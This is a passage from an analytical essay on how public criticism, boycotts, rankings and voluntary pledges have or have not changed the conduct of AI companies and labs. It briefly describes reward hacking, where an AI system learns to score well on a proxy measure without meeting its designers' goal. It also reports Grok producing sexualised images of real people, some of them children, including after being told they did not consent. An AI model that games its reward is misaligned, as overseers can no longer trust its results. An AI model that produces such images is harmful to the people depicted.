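The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak says managers told him they were dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Wang says managers cited her repeated access to an executive's email, which she had asked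 the company to switch off nearly a year earlier. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so the public reason for her dismissal is unclear.

The timing fits both accounts, because a leak had just occurred and the three had been pressing their concerns for months. It would help to know whether any of the other employees OpenAI questioned had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, but the company hasn't said, and it hasn't given the three a written explanation. The dismissals don't prove retaliation, but the company's secrecy makes it hard for colleagues to know which conduct is safe.

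On 8 October the three published a letter asking OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and to protect open discussion with them. OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI later said it had run a pilot inside the company with researchers from METR and Redwood, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Little of this can be attributed to the letter, because Altman had promised wider access for evaluators on 12 September, before the dismissals.

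OpenAI stood by its decision to fire them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible whatever the company intended.

### Whether safety researchers should speak out

A year before the dismissals, Ishual and Bagiński (2025), in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, argued that many people join AI companies to make them safer while privately believing that the race is unacceptably dangerous. They wanted these people to say so publicly and support a ban on AGI. They suggested that an employee could do this without resigning, by saying that the company would stop if enough others did and would otherwise try to win.

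Supporters of pressure from employees think that researchers' silence about the danger misleads officials, who look to researchers inside the companies to learn whether it is real. When these researchers talk cheerfully about their technical work, listeners may conclude that they have the danger under control. One supporter thought that even a dozen respected people at a single company could make concern about the danger normal there. He also argued that governments would take notice if all the alignment researchers resigned together.

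A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed. He thought a ban was politically hopeless, and he doubted that a few more voices would matter when Hinton had already spoken and the heads of the companies had not called for a halt. He also thought senior managers might come to see safety staff as troublemakers, which would make it harder to influence important decisions. He preferred internal memos and messages in company-wide channels. He thought a mass resignation might not work either, because a company could present its routine work on making models follow instructions as alignment research, and officials might not notice the difference.

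Someone who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind said he used to agree with the cautious view but had changed his mind. He had been afraid to speak publicly even when he hardly cared whether he kept his job. He now thought that most people in a company take their cue from what others seem to think, and that a few who speak honestly can therefore change a great deal.

Some staff are quiet because they disagree with a ban. One person at OpenAI opposed any ban or pause but defended a colleague's right to call for one. An Anthropic employee thought a worldwide moratorium would be an improvement, but kept working on more capable models because he wanted the company to have influence. He said he would probably quit if he believed that many people at other companies felt as he did. Public statements could matter a good deal to someone like him, because they would show him how many people at other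 companies were ready to act.

The DeepMind researcher had expected that no more than 50 employees, out of thousands, would publicly ask for everyone to stop. In July 2026 more than 1,000 signed a letter with a milder request, a slowdown, after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed many of them. He had also predicted that companies would avoid firing people for their opinions, since that would create martyrs. OpenAI insisted that it had not fired anyone for their opinions, which suggests that it saw the same danger, especially as the dismissals had drawn lawmakers' attention.

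McLaughlin criticised the Pentagon deal in public and said he was proud to work somewhere that allowed such criticism. According to OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni lost their jobs over how they handled information. A company that tolerates dissent but guards its information can still keep outside critics from getting the evidence they need. Officials may worry if an employee tells them the work is reckless, but they will find it easier to act if she can also show them what happened.

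## Whether outside exposure changes products, disclosures and plans

Outsiders can find problems at a company without being told by its staff, by testing its products, tracking how long a promised document takes to appear, or reading a leaked plan. Publishing what they find sometimes changes what the company does, and in one case researchers measured the change.

### Naming three companies and not two others

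In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. In April and May 2017, they ran software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They chose clear official photographs, which should be easy to classify.

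Microsoft's program identified gender correctly 93.7% of the time overall. It made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women, and the other two programs misclassified more than a third of them. To test whether worse photographs explained the gap, *Gender Shades* also reports results for South Africa alone, where the portraits were as sharp as the European ones. All three programs still did worst on darker-skinned women.

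The companies received their results before the study came out in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019) ran the same portraits through the latest versions of the companies' products. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not tested or named.

| Company | Named in the first study | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors overall, 2018 |
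|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The portraits included about 271 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's program misjudged about 56 of them in 2017 and about 4 in 2018. Amazon's program misjudged about 85 in 2018.

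The comparison can't establish that publicly naming the three companies caused the difference, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's program had misclassified half of the darker-skinned women that year, it would have since improved by nearly 19 percentage points without anyone naming it, about as much as Microsoft's did. Face analysis was improving quickly in those years, and the three companies may already have been developing better versions. Five companies are also too few to rule out chance differences between them.

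The comparison shows that general publicity had not been enough to get Amazon and Kairos to fix the fault. The first study got wide press coverage, and any company selling face analysis could have run a similar test on its own product. Six months later, both companies were still selling programs that misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

A company's product can also do better on a test than in use, especially if the company knows which test its critics will repeat. IBM tested its new version on its own set of similar faces and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. Outside measurements of factory pollution have also been much higher than the factories' own estimates.

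Correcting the error required little sacrifice from the companies. They had a commercial reason as well as a moral one, because a program that recognises more faces is a better product. Critics of Amazon also wanted it to stop selling face recognition to the police, which meant giving up customers. Amazon disputed the second study when it appeared in January 2019 and kept selling to the police. It suspended police use in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a police officer, and IBM abandoned general-purpose face recognition the same week. The audits had given critics a good argument, but the protests are the more obvious reason for the timing.

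### The boycott of KAIST

KAIST, one of South Korea's top universities, opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems on 20 February 2018. The Korea Times reported that the centre would develop AI for weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, and other researchers asked the university's president to promise that it would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They received no such promise and announced a boycott on 4 April.

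*AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces their letter. The signatories, eventually 56 people including Bengio and Hinton, said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until its president made the promise. He made it within a day, almost word for word. The researchers called off the boycott five days after announcing it.

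The KAIST boycott is a very clear example of conditional blame. The letter stated exactly what would end it, and the signatories ended it once KAIST met that condition. Their blame also mattered to KAIST, because a university that wants an international reputation needs the leading people in its field to work with it. KAIST could keep their cooperation by issuing a statement.

Publicity probably produced KAIST's statement, since a private request had failed, but it is less clear that the university changed anything else. It denied any plan for autonomous weapons as soon as a reporter contacted it, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). The president described a centre for logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training in Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*. If his description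 was accurate, he ruled out work that KAIST had never planned to do.

Korean reports had mentioned armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines. *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018) ran under a line saying that KAIST vowed to develop "AI weapons" despite the controversy. The university may therefore have dropped or reworded a real plan, but the boycotters could not inspect the laboratory. Walsh at first said that the university president's reply left "some questions unanswered" (Crowder, 2018).

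The centre kept its military purpose. Taipei Times (2018) lists command and control, navigation for large uncrewed undersea vehicles, and object tracking and recognition among the centre's remaining subjects. Object-tracking software can be useful in a weapon whether or not a person decides when to fire.

KAIST's military ties also continued after the boycott. It signed another research agreement with Hanwha Systems in 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. In 2023 the South Korean army moved a research centre to the campus, with divisions for unmanned systems and for AI, according to KED Global's *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST*. In 2025 KAIST joined more than ten universities and companies in a Hanwha agreement on defence AI that begins with air defence, according to The Asia Business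 Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*.

None of this necessarily breaks the promise. The boycotters never asked KAIST to give up military research, and Walsh thought AI had legitimate military uses, such as clearing minefields. They got what they asked for, and it still let the university do nearly everything it wanted to do.

### System cards that came late or not at all

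OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024 without a system card. In its safety framework, the company had promised a public scorecard rating each model in several categories of risk, such as cyberattacks and persuasion, but it gave GPT-4o only an overall rating of "medium". A critic pointed out these gaps on a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Five days later, on 8 August, OpenAI published a system card with the ratings for each category.

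The card described tests by more than 100 outside experts, so most of the work must have come before the complaint, which was made only five days before publication. OpenAI had begun offering the model's new voice mode to some customers on 30 July, and much of the card was about the risks of a model that talks. American senators had also been questioning the company about its safety practices. The complaint may have brought publication forward by a few days or had no effect, and no memo or testimony from inside OpenAI shows which.

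In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model meant mainly for software developers, and again published no card. When researchers and journalists complained, the company answered that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and that it would not publish a separate card. The demand was similar to the one in the earlier case, and meeting it can't have taken much more effort, but the public criticism failed. OpenAI had apparently decided that hardly anyone whose opinion mattered to it would hold the omission against it.

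Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called the release experimental. In early April, journalists pointed out that the model card was missing, although Google had publicly committed to reporting on the safety of its models. Google published the card on 16 April, about two weeks after the first of these reports and 22 days after the release. Critics thought it had too little detail to be of much use. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added some information about outside testing.

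Google had said that a model card would follow, so the coverage may have affected when the card appeared and how long it was more than whether it appeared. In August 2025, sixty British legislators signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking a pledge it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the day the public can use it, to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside organisations that test each model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and it did not adopt a fixed timetable in response.

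Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched the model in November 2025, as the legislators had wanted. Embarrassment over the earlier delay may have helped. But in September California had passed a law that would soon require large developers to publish such information with new models, and European rules were adding similar pressure. A company preparing to comply would have started publishing cards at launch anyway.

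xAI took longer still. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible. A card appeared the following month. These critics were the kind of skilled peers whose contempt Landers and Sznycer would expect to hurt most, though they also worked for xAI's competitors, which made their criticism easier to dismiss.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and two attorneys general

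Reversing a restructuring is much harder than publishing a missing document. In December 2024 OpenAI said it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit that controlled the business would have lost that control and received shares in the new company.

Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI over its turn towards profit. In April 2025 a group that included former employees and Hinton published a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. On 5 May, about two weeks later, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all.

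In this case OpenAI gave its reason directly, saying it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The explanation is plausible because the attorneys general could have gone to court to block the change, although a company also has a motive to flatter officials who are still reviewing its plans. The people who wrote the letter had no such power, but they could supply arguments and make it embarrassing for an attorney general to approve the original plan. As Johnston had expected, official scrutiny changed the terms of the conversion without stopping it.

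How much OpenAI gave up is debatable. When it completed the restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit held about 26% of the new company and kept the right to appoint the company's board. The attorneys general also obtained safety commitments, including one that allows a committee of the nonprofit's board to halt a model's release. A future board could use these powers at great cost to shareholders.

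But OpenAI got most of what it needed commercially. It conceded formal control to the nonprofit, but the restructuring still removed the old limits on investors' returns, which made it easier to raise money. SoftBank, a large investor, had reserved the right to halve a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Keeping the nonprofit in charge did not cost OpenAI that money.

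### Grok's sexualised images

Around the start of January 2026, users of Musk's social network X found that they could post a photograph of a woman and have Grok produce a picture of her in a bikini or less. Grok posted huge numbers of these pictures publicly, and some were of children. Women shown in the images protested, and newspapers around the world covered the story.

On 9 January xAI restricted the feature on X to paying subscribers. The British government said this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. On 14 January California's attorney general announced an investigation, and X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on the platform to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing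 clothing.

The sequence suggests that public shame had some effect but that governments had more. After about a week of press coverage and complaints, and the first official warnings, xAI limited the feature but kept it as a paid product. It went further only after two countries had cut off access and a regulator with the power to impose large fines had begun work on the case. One can't cleanly separate the two influences, since public disgust was part of the reason governments acted so fast.

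The main image generators from OpenAI and Google already refused most requests of this kind, so xAI was catching up with an existing standard, and its competitors would not have gained much by offering the feature it gave up. But when Reuters reporters tested Grok later in January, it still sometimes produced sexualised pictures of people after being told that they did not consent.

Other companies responded to the worsening public mood by working on their image. Microsoft AI recruited a marketing chief from Pinterest, and Nvidia appointed its first. Digiday's *AI companies are staffing up for a reputation fight* mentions the Grok scandal among several reasons for the wider run of hiring. In McDonnell and King's study, boycotted companies reacted in much the same way. The hires aren't evidence that Microsoft or Nvidia made its products safer or less safe.

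### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Late in 2026 it emerged that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft law on frontier AI. Rob Wiblin attacked its rules on who could stop a dangerous project, as part of his case for holding companies to account. He says the draft would let the federal government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. The government would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, explain how it could happen, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would not have to defer to the regulator.

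An order would last 45 days, after which the government would have to prove its case again. The government would need to win eight or nine times to hold back a model for a year.

The draft would also have stopped states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, admit independent evaluators or report incidents. That would have undone most of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, including the Illinois audit law that Anthropic said it had been the first developer to support. Another clause listed the power to halt an imminently dangerous model among the powers states would lose. The leaked text did not connect that clause to the part that overrides state law, so states would have kept the power, but Wiblin thinks the drafters meant to take it away from them.

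People who follow AI policy attacked the bill online. Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, though he attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic then said it would rewrite the language on state law. According to Wiblin, the revision would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether developers have a kill switch, but states could not themselves halt the training or release of models.

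Criticism probably prompted the revision, given the timing and Amodei's admission. Anthropic presents itself as the developer that wants regulation, so being accused of weakening it did more damage than it would have done to a company that opposes such laws outright. But lobbyists often include demands in a first draft that they expect to trade away, and Anthropic may have planned to give some ground once Congress became involved. It also feared giving broad powers to an administration that had already punished it, which is a reason for its position unrelated to escaping oversight.

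Anthropic seems to have revised its position where it had less to lose. It changed its view on a state standard for evaluators, which would add some paperwork and might improve the evaluations, but not on a state's power to stop a training run, which could set the company back months in a race.

### Two hunger strikes

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop developing frontier AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week, Sheremet after a little over two weeks, and Reichstadter after about a month.

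The strikes drew international press coverage but no concession. It is easy to see why Reichstadter's demand failed, because it would have required Anthropic to give up its business. Trazzi asked for much less. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. DeepMind would not have had to stop until its competitors agreed, and none seemed likely to.

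Hassabis may have refused because he didn't want to look easy to pressure and encourage more hunger strikes. The three strikers could also withhold little that the company needed. A hunger strike pressures its target mainly through onlookers who blame the target for the striker's suffering. Most onlookers either had not heard of DeepMind's part in the AI race or did not think it was wrong.

In January 2026 an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined it, and he said he thought so. This is close to the statement Trazzi had wanted, but it came four months after the strike and in answer to a direct question. Hassabis had also long said he would prefer slower and more cooperative development, so the strike probably did not create his opinion, though it might have prompted the question.

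### What companies gave and what they kept

| Demand | Source of pressure | Days to response | Cost of yielding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST to rule out weapons without human control | 56 AI researchers | 1 or fewer | Very low | KAIST promised, and its military research continued |
| OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's system card | A critic on a forum, after senators' questions | 5 | Low | The card appeared 87 days after launch |
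| OpenAI to publish a card for GPT-4.1 | Researchers and journalists | Refused | Low | No card |
| Google to publish Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card | Researchers and journalists | About 13 | Low | A thin card appeared 22 days after release |
| Google to fix a timetable for safety reports | 60 British legislators | No concession | Low to moderate | No timetable |
| OpenAI to leave its nonprofit in control | Former staff, scientists, a lawsuit and two attorneys general | About 14 from the open letter, 129 from the plan | Moderate, possibly high later | The nonprofit kept control, and limits on investors' returns ended |
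| xAI to stop Grok undressing people | Victims, journalists, regulators and governments | About 7 for a partial limit, 14 for a wider one | Low to moderate | X restricted the feature, with gaps |
| Anthropic to preserve states' powers in its draft bill | Policy experts and other critics | Some weeks at most | Low for evaluation standards, high for power to halt training | Anthropic promised to revise the cheaper part |
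| Anthropic to stop frontier development | One hunger striker | No concession | Extremely high | None |
| Google DeepMind to promise a joint halt | Two hunger strikers | No concession | Low until rivals agreed | None at the time |

The costs are rough judgements, because no company has published its own estimates. The cases are also among the better known, and a list of every complaint about an AI company would contain far more refusals.

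When developers did respond, they usually did so within about two weeks and gave critics the easier part of what they wanted. KAIST made a promise but kept its arms partner. xAI first tried to satisfy its critics while still selling the feature. A quick concession may mean that the campaign was strong or only that the concession was easy, so it helps campaigners to check what the developer has kept.

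The two biggest changes AI companies made, to OpenAI's restructuring and to Grok, both involved officials with legal power over the company. Private critics helped get those officials' attention in both cases. Neither case shows that reputational pressure is enough by itself, but the officials might have acted more slowly or accepted weaker terms if nobody had been watching them.

Developers sometimes refused even requests that were easy to meet. OpenAI could easily have written a system card for GPT-4.1, and DeepMind could have made a conditional promise that its rivals would probably never have tested. Johnston's rule explains these refusals, because the companies could also expect almost no harm from refusing. Few customers or recruits were going to leave over either decision. KAIST, by contrast, would have lost the goodwill of many of the best-known people in its field by refusing to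 write one sentence.

How easily a developer can meet a demand can also depend on its timing. Once a model is on sale, publishing its safety tests takes some staff time and causes a little embarrassment. If critics insist on seeing the tests before launch, the developer may have to delay a finished model to complete them, and every week of delay gives competitors a chance to catch up. GPT-4o had been in use for almost three months when its system card appeared, so readers learned what OpenAI had found too late to argue for fixes before release.

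## Whether rankings and public promises hold

A ranking puts pressure on all developers at once, while a complaint about one missing system card affects only the company that left it out. Researchers score every company on the same questions and publish the results in order. Executives of companies near the bottom feel embarrassed in front of recruits and customers, and those near the top want to stay there, so scores should rise as companies compete.

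A company that makes a public promise sets its own standard, so critics can shame it for falling short without first arguing about what the standard should be.

### Three editions of a transparency index

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University helped launch the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, he said he hoped comparison with competitors would motivate companies to be more open. The index covers developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company discloses, such as whether it reports the wages of the people who prepare its training data, and award a point for every yes.

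| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that sent a report | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | None requested | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 of 19 contacted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 of 23 contacted | 41 | 95 |

The 21-point rise in 2024 may reflect a change in how the researchers collected answers as well as the ranking's influence on companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 questions as the first edition. In 2023 the researchers searched for published information themselves, but in 2024 they asked each company to send a report, which they then made public. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies used those reports to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 questions. If each of these disclosures earned a point, together they would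 account for about four-fifths of the rise.

Every company that the researchers assessed in both years disclosed something new, and several set up internal procedures for doing so. Some answers took little effort, such as a few companies' statements that they hadn't used human labour to create training data. Other answers revealed for the first time how much computing power had gone into a company's models. Nobody asked a similar group of companies for the same information without ranking them, so we can't tell how much the companies were responding to embarrassment and how much to being asked.

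The fall in 2025 is even harder to interpret. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and reworked the rest, often making them stricter. A company could previously earn a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information as a year earlier could therefore lose points.

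The researchers also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 points each, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 29. The other nine companies average about 49, so adding these four accounts for roughly half of the fall in the average from 58.

Most of the large companies scored lower than before. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and the French developer Mistral 37. Meta and OpenAI had led the six companies that appear in all three editions, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last. But AI21 Labs, a smaller Israeli developer, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, and IBM scored 95, 10 points above the highest score in 2024.

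Some companies did become less open, regardless of the questions they were asked. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Half as many companies sent in reports as the year before. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part and received no score, so refusing spared them a potentially embarrassing result. Anthropic and Mistral also sent no report, but the researchers scored them using the information they could find.

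The best sign that scoring changes what companies disclose is how they responded to their draft scores before publication. In 2025 the researchers sent each company its draft score and gave it a week to respond. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 questions on average, and their scores rose by nearly 10 points. Some of the increase came from companies pointing out information the researchers had missed, but the companies evidently thought the score was worth some staff time.

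No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by mid-October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 results as the latest.

### Why large companies settle in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have no incentive to be highly transparent. Coming last attracts press coverage, but hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because its developer ranked third instead of sixth.

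The scores fit that explanation, but five companies could also score similarly because they have similar reasons to keep quiet. Authors and publishers are suing several developers over training data, and a developer that describes its data gives them evidence. Developers also treat details of their computing power as a commercial secret. These concerns would discourage a company from disclosing more even if it badly wanted to come first.

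Developers' customers seem to explain their behavior more than the ranking does. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and the public. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on the model's risks, so it wants to know how the developer made it, and IBM advertises its models as trustworthy for that reason. This supports the view that pressure works best when it comes from people who can withhold money.

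A high score is also weak evidence of safety, because the researchers measure disclosure and many of their questions are about things like energy use and terms of service. Only four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before releasing it and published the results at launch.

### What companies promised governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary promises to the White House about testing, security and openness. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no criteria and looked for evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

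Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score on this promise was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

The 11 companies may still have guarded their models. The researchers counted only evidence that the companies had published, and just one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything. Some had security reasons for saying little, and some of the signatories hardly build models. When the transparency researchers asked about the same subject in 2025, eight of their 13 companies described how they protected their weights, some for the first time, though these descriptions don't prove that the protection works.

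The scores are therefore better evidence of what the public can check than of what companies did. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the promises. A high score also doesn't show that a promise changed a company's behavior, since OpenAI was already using outside experts to test its models before the July 2023 promises.

A later promise was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published their first framework within about a week of the Paris meeting, which suggests that the deadline determined at least the timing. xAI published only a draft and took six months to finish it, after saying it would do so within three.

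Tyler Johnston graded the frameworks on a public tracker and was disappointed. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, he described seeing little urgency or rigour, although many people had expected a "race to the top" in which companies would compete on safety to win staff and public trust. The policies claimed to deal with the risks but differed mostly in how vague they were. Johnston told readers not to take his grades too seriously, since they were one person's opinion. Still, two signatories, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, had not published a full framework by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

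### Grades for safety

The AI Safety Index grades companies on more than disclosure. Twice a year the Future of Life Institute collects published documents and survey answers, and a panel of independent experts gives each developer a grade from A to F. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody", in an IEEE Spectrum article reposted as *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. But a company that publicly receives an F is still likely to feel shamed.

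In July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. All of them except Mistral had been graded in the previous edition, in December 2025, and since then one grade had risen, three had stayed the same and four had fallen. The institute had added two topics, military use and the handling of serious incidents, so some companies' grades may have fallen without any change in their behaviour.

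Meta is the most likely example of a company that improved because of the index. Its grade rose from an F in 2024 to a D+ by 2026, after it published a more detailed safety framework and offered rewards to outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But Meta's first framework coincided with the Seoul deadline, and the institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The institute doesn't claim credit for any of these changes, and no company appears to have attributed one to its grade.

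Participation has not grown much either. Five of eight companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine answered the next one. Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't reply, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, which makes models that anyone can download and modify, told AFP that the criteria didn't suit its approach. A company that doesn't respect the graders can dismiss their verdict, much as Miceli and Castelfranchi's account of shame would predict.

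### Looking better without being safer

Critics call a corporate ethics programme "ethics-washing" when the company talks about responsibility to protect its reputation but makes its decisions on other grounds. Johnston worries that campaigners can cause this themselves, because companies under pressure may learn to improve their image instead of their conduct. He compares this to a known problem in training AI systems, where a system rewarded on a measurable substitute for its designers' goal learns to score well on that measure without achieving the goal.

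Companies have changed how they talk. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 64 times in 2022 and 687 times in 2024, while "ethics" and related words never appeared more than seven times in a year. The researchers interpret this as OpenAI choosing the vocabulary that suits it. But OpenAI was also releasing more powerful models in those years and may have been doing more safety work. Word counts can't show whether its conduct changed as much as its language.

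The transparency index is a somewhat better test. If companies had become more open in general in 2024, they should have scored reasonably well when the researchers changed the questions. Most scored worse, as one would expect if they had mainly learned to answer the old ones. Stricter marking explains some of the drop, so the test isn't conclusive.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that public reassurances from leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. This finding is closer to what critics allege, but it rests on the judgement of seven experts, some of whom have campaigned for stricter control of AI.

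Even a promise made for appearances can be useful later, because outsiders can quote it. Critics noticed that xAI's framework was late only because the company had given a date for it. Google and Anthropic each made a more famous promise that was specific enough for everyone to see when the company withdrew it.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. The pledge seems to have affected its business for a while. That October, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

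Google deleted the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior executive, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on national security. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law but no longer ruled out any particular use. Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law.

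Google suffered little for the change. Its parent company's shares fell about 7% the next day, but the parent had also reported disappointing cloud sales and a huge spending plan that same evening. About 300 of Google DeepMind's staff in London reportedly sought to join a union that spring, partly over military work, far fewer than had signed the letter against Maven. In July the Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million.

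The response may have been muted partly because Google no longer looked worse than its rivals. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and by that November Meta and Anthropic had opened their models to American defence agencies. This left employees who objected with no obvious company to leave for and critics with no good example to cite.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

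Anthropic promised in its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up with the dangers. A new version in February 2026 dropped that promise. Anthropic would now consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

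Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky had made a similar argument the year before, saying that rivals would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal. Anthropic also said that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model was dangerous, and that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. The company deserves some credit for admitting that it wouldn't keep its promise before it had to act on it.

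Critics thought the admission itself did damage. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said companies were backing away from their promise to release new systems only with adequate safeguards. It also reports the institute's fear that each retreat would push other companies to lower their standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place. But Anthropic can't have started the process, because OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it might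 relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

A company can gain from making a promise like this and later gain from withdrawing it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that in 2023 a company sees a 2% chance that its promise will force a pause costing $1 billion. The expected cost is $20 million, and the promise attracts recruits and goodwill worth $50 million, so the company makes it. Three years later, winning the race is worth more and the dangers are closer. The company now sees a 50% chance of a pause costing $10 billion, an expected cost of $5 billion. Withdrawing the promise would cost only $100 million in bad publicity, so the company withdraws it. To prevent that, critics would have to raise the cost of withdrawal to at least $5 billion.

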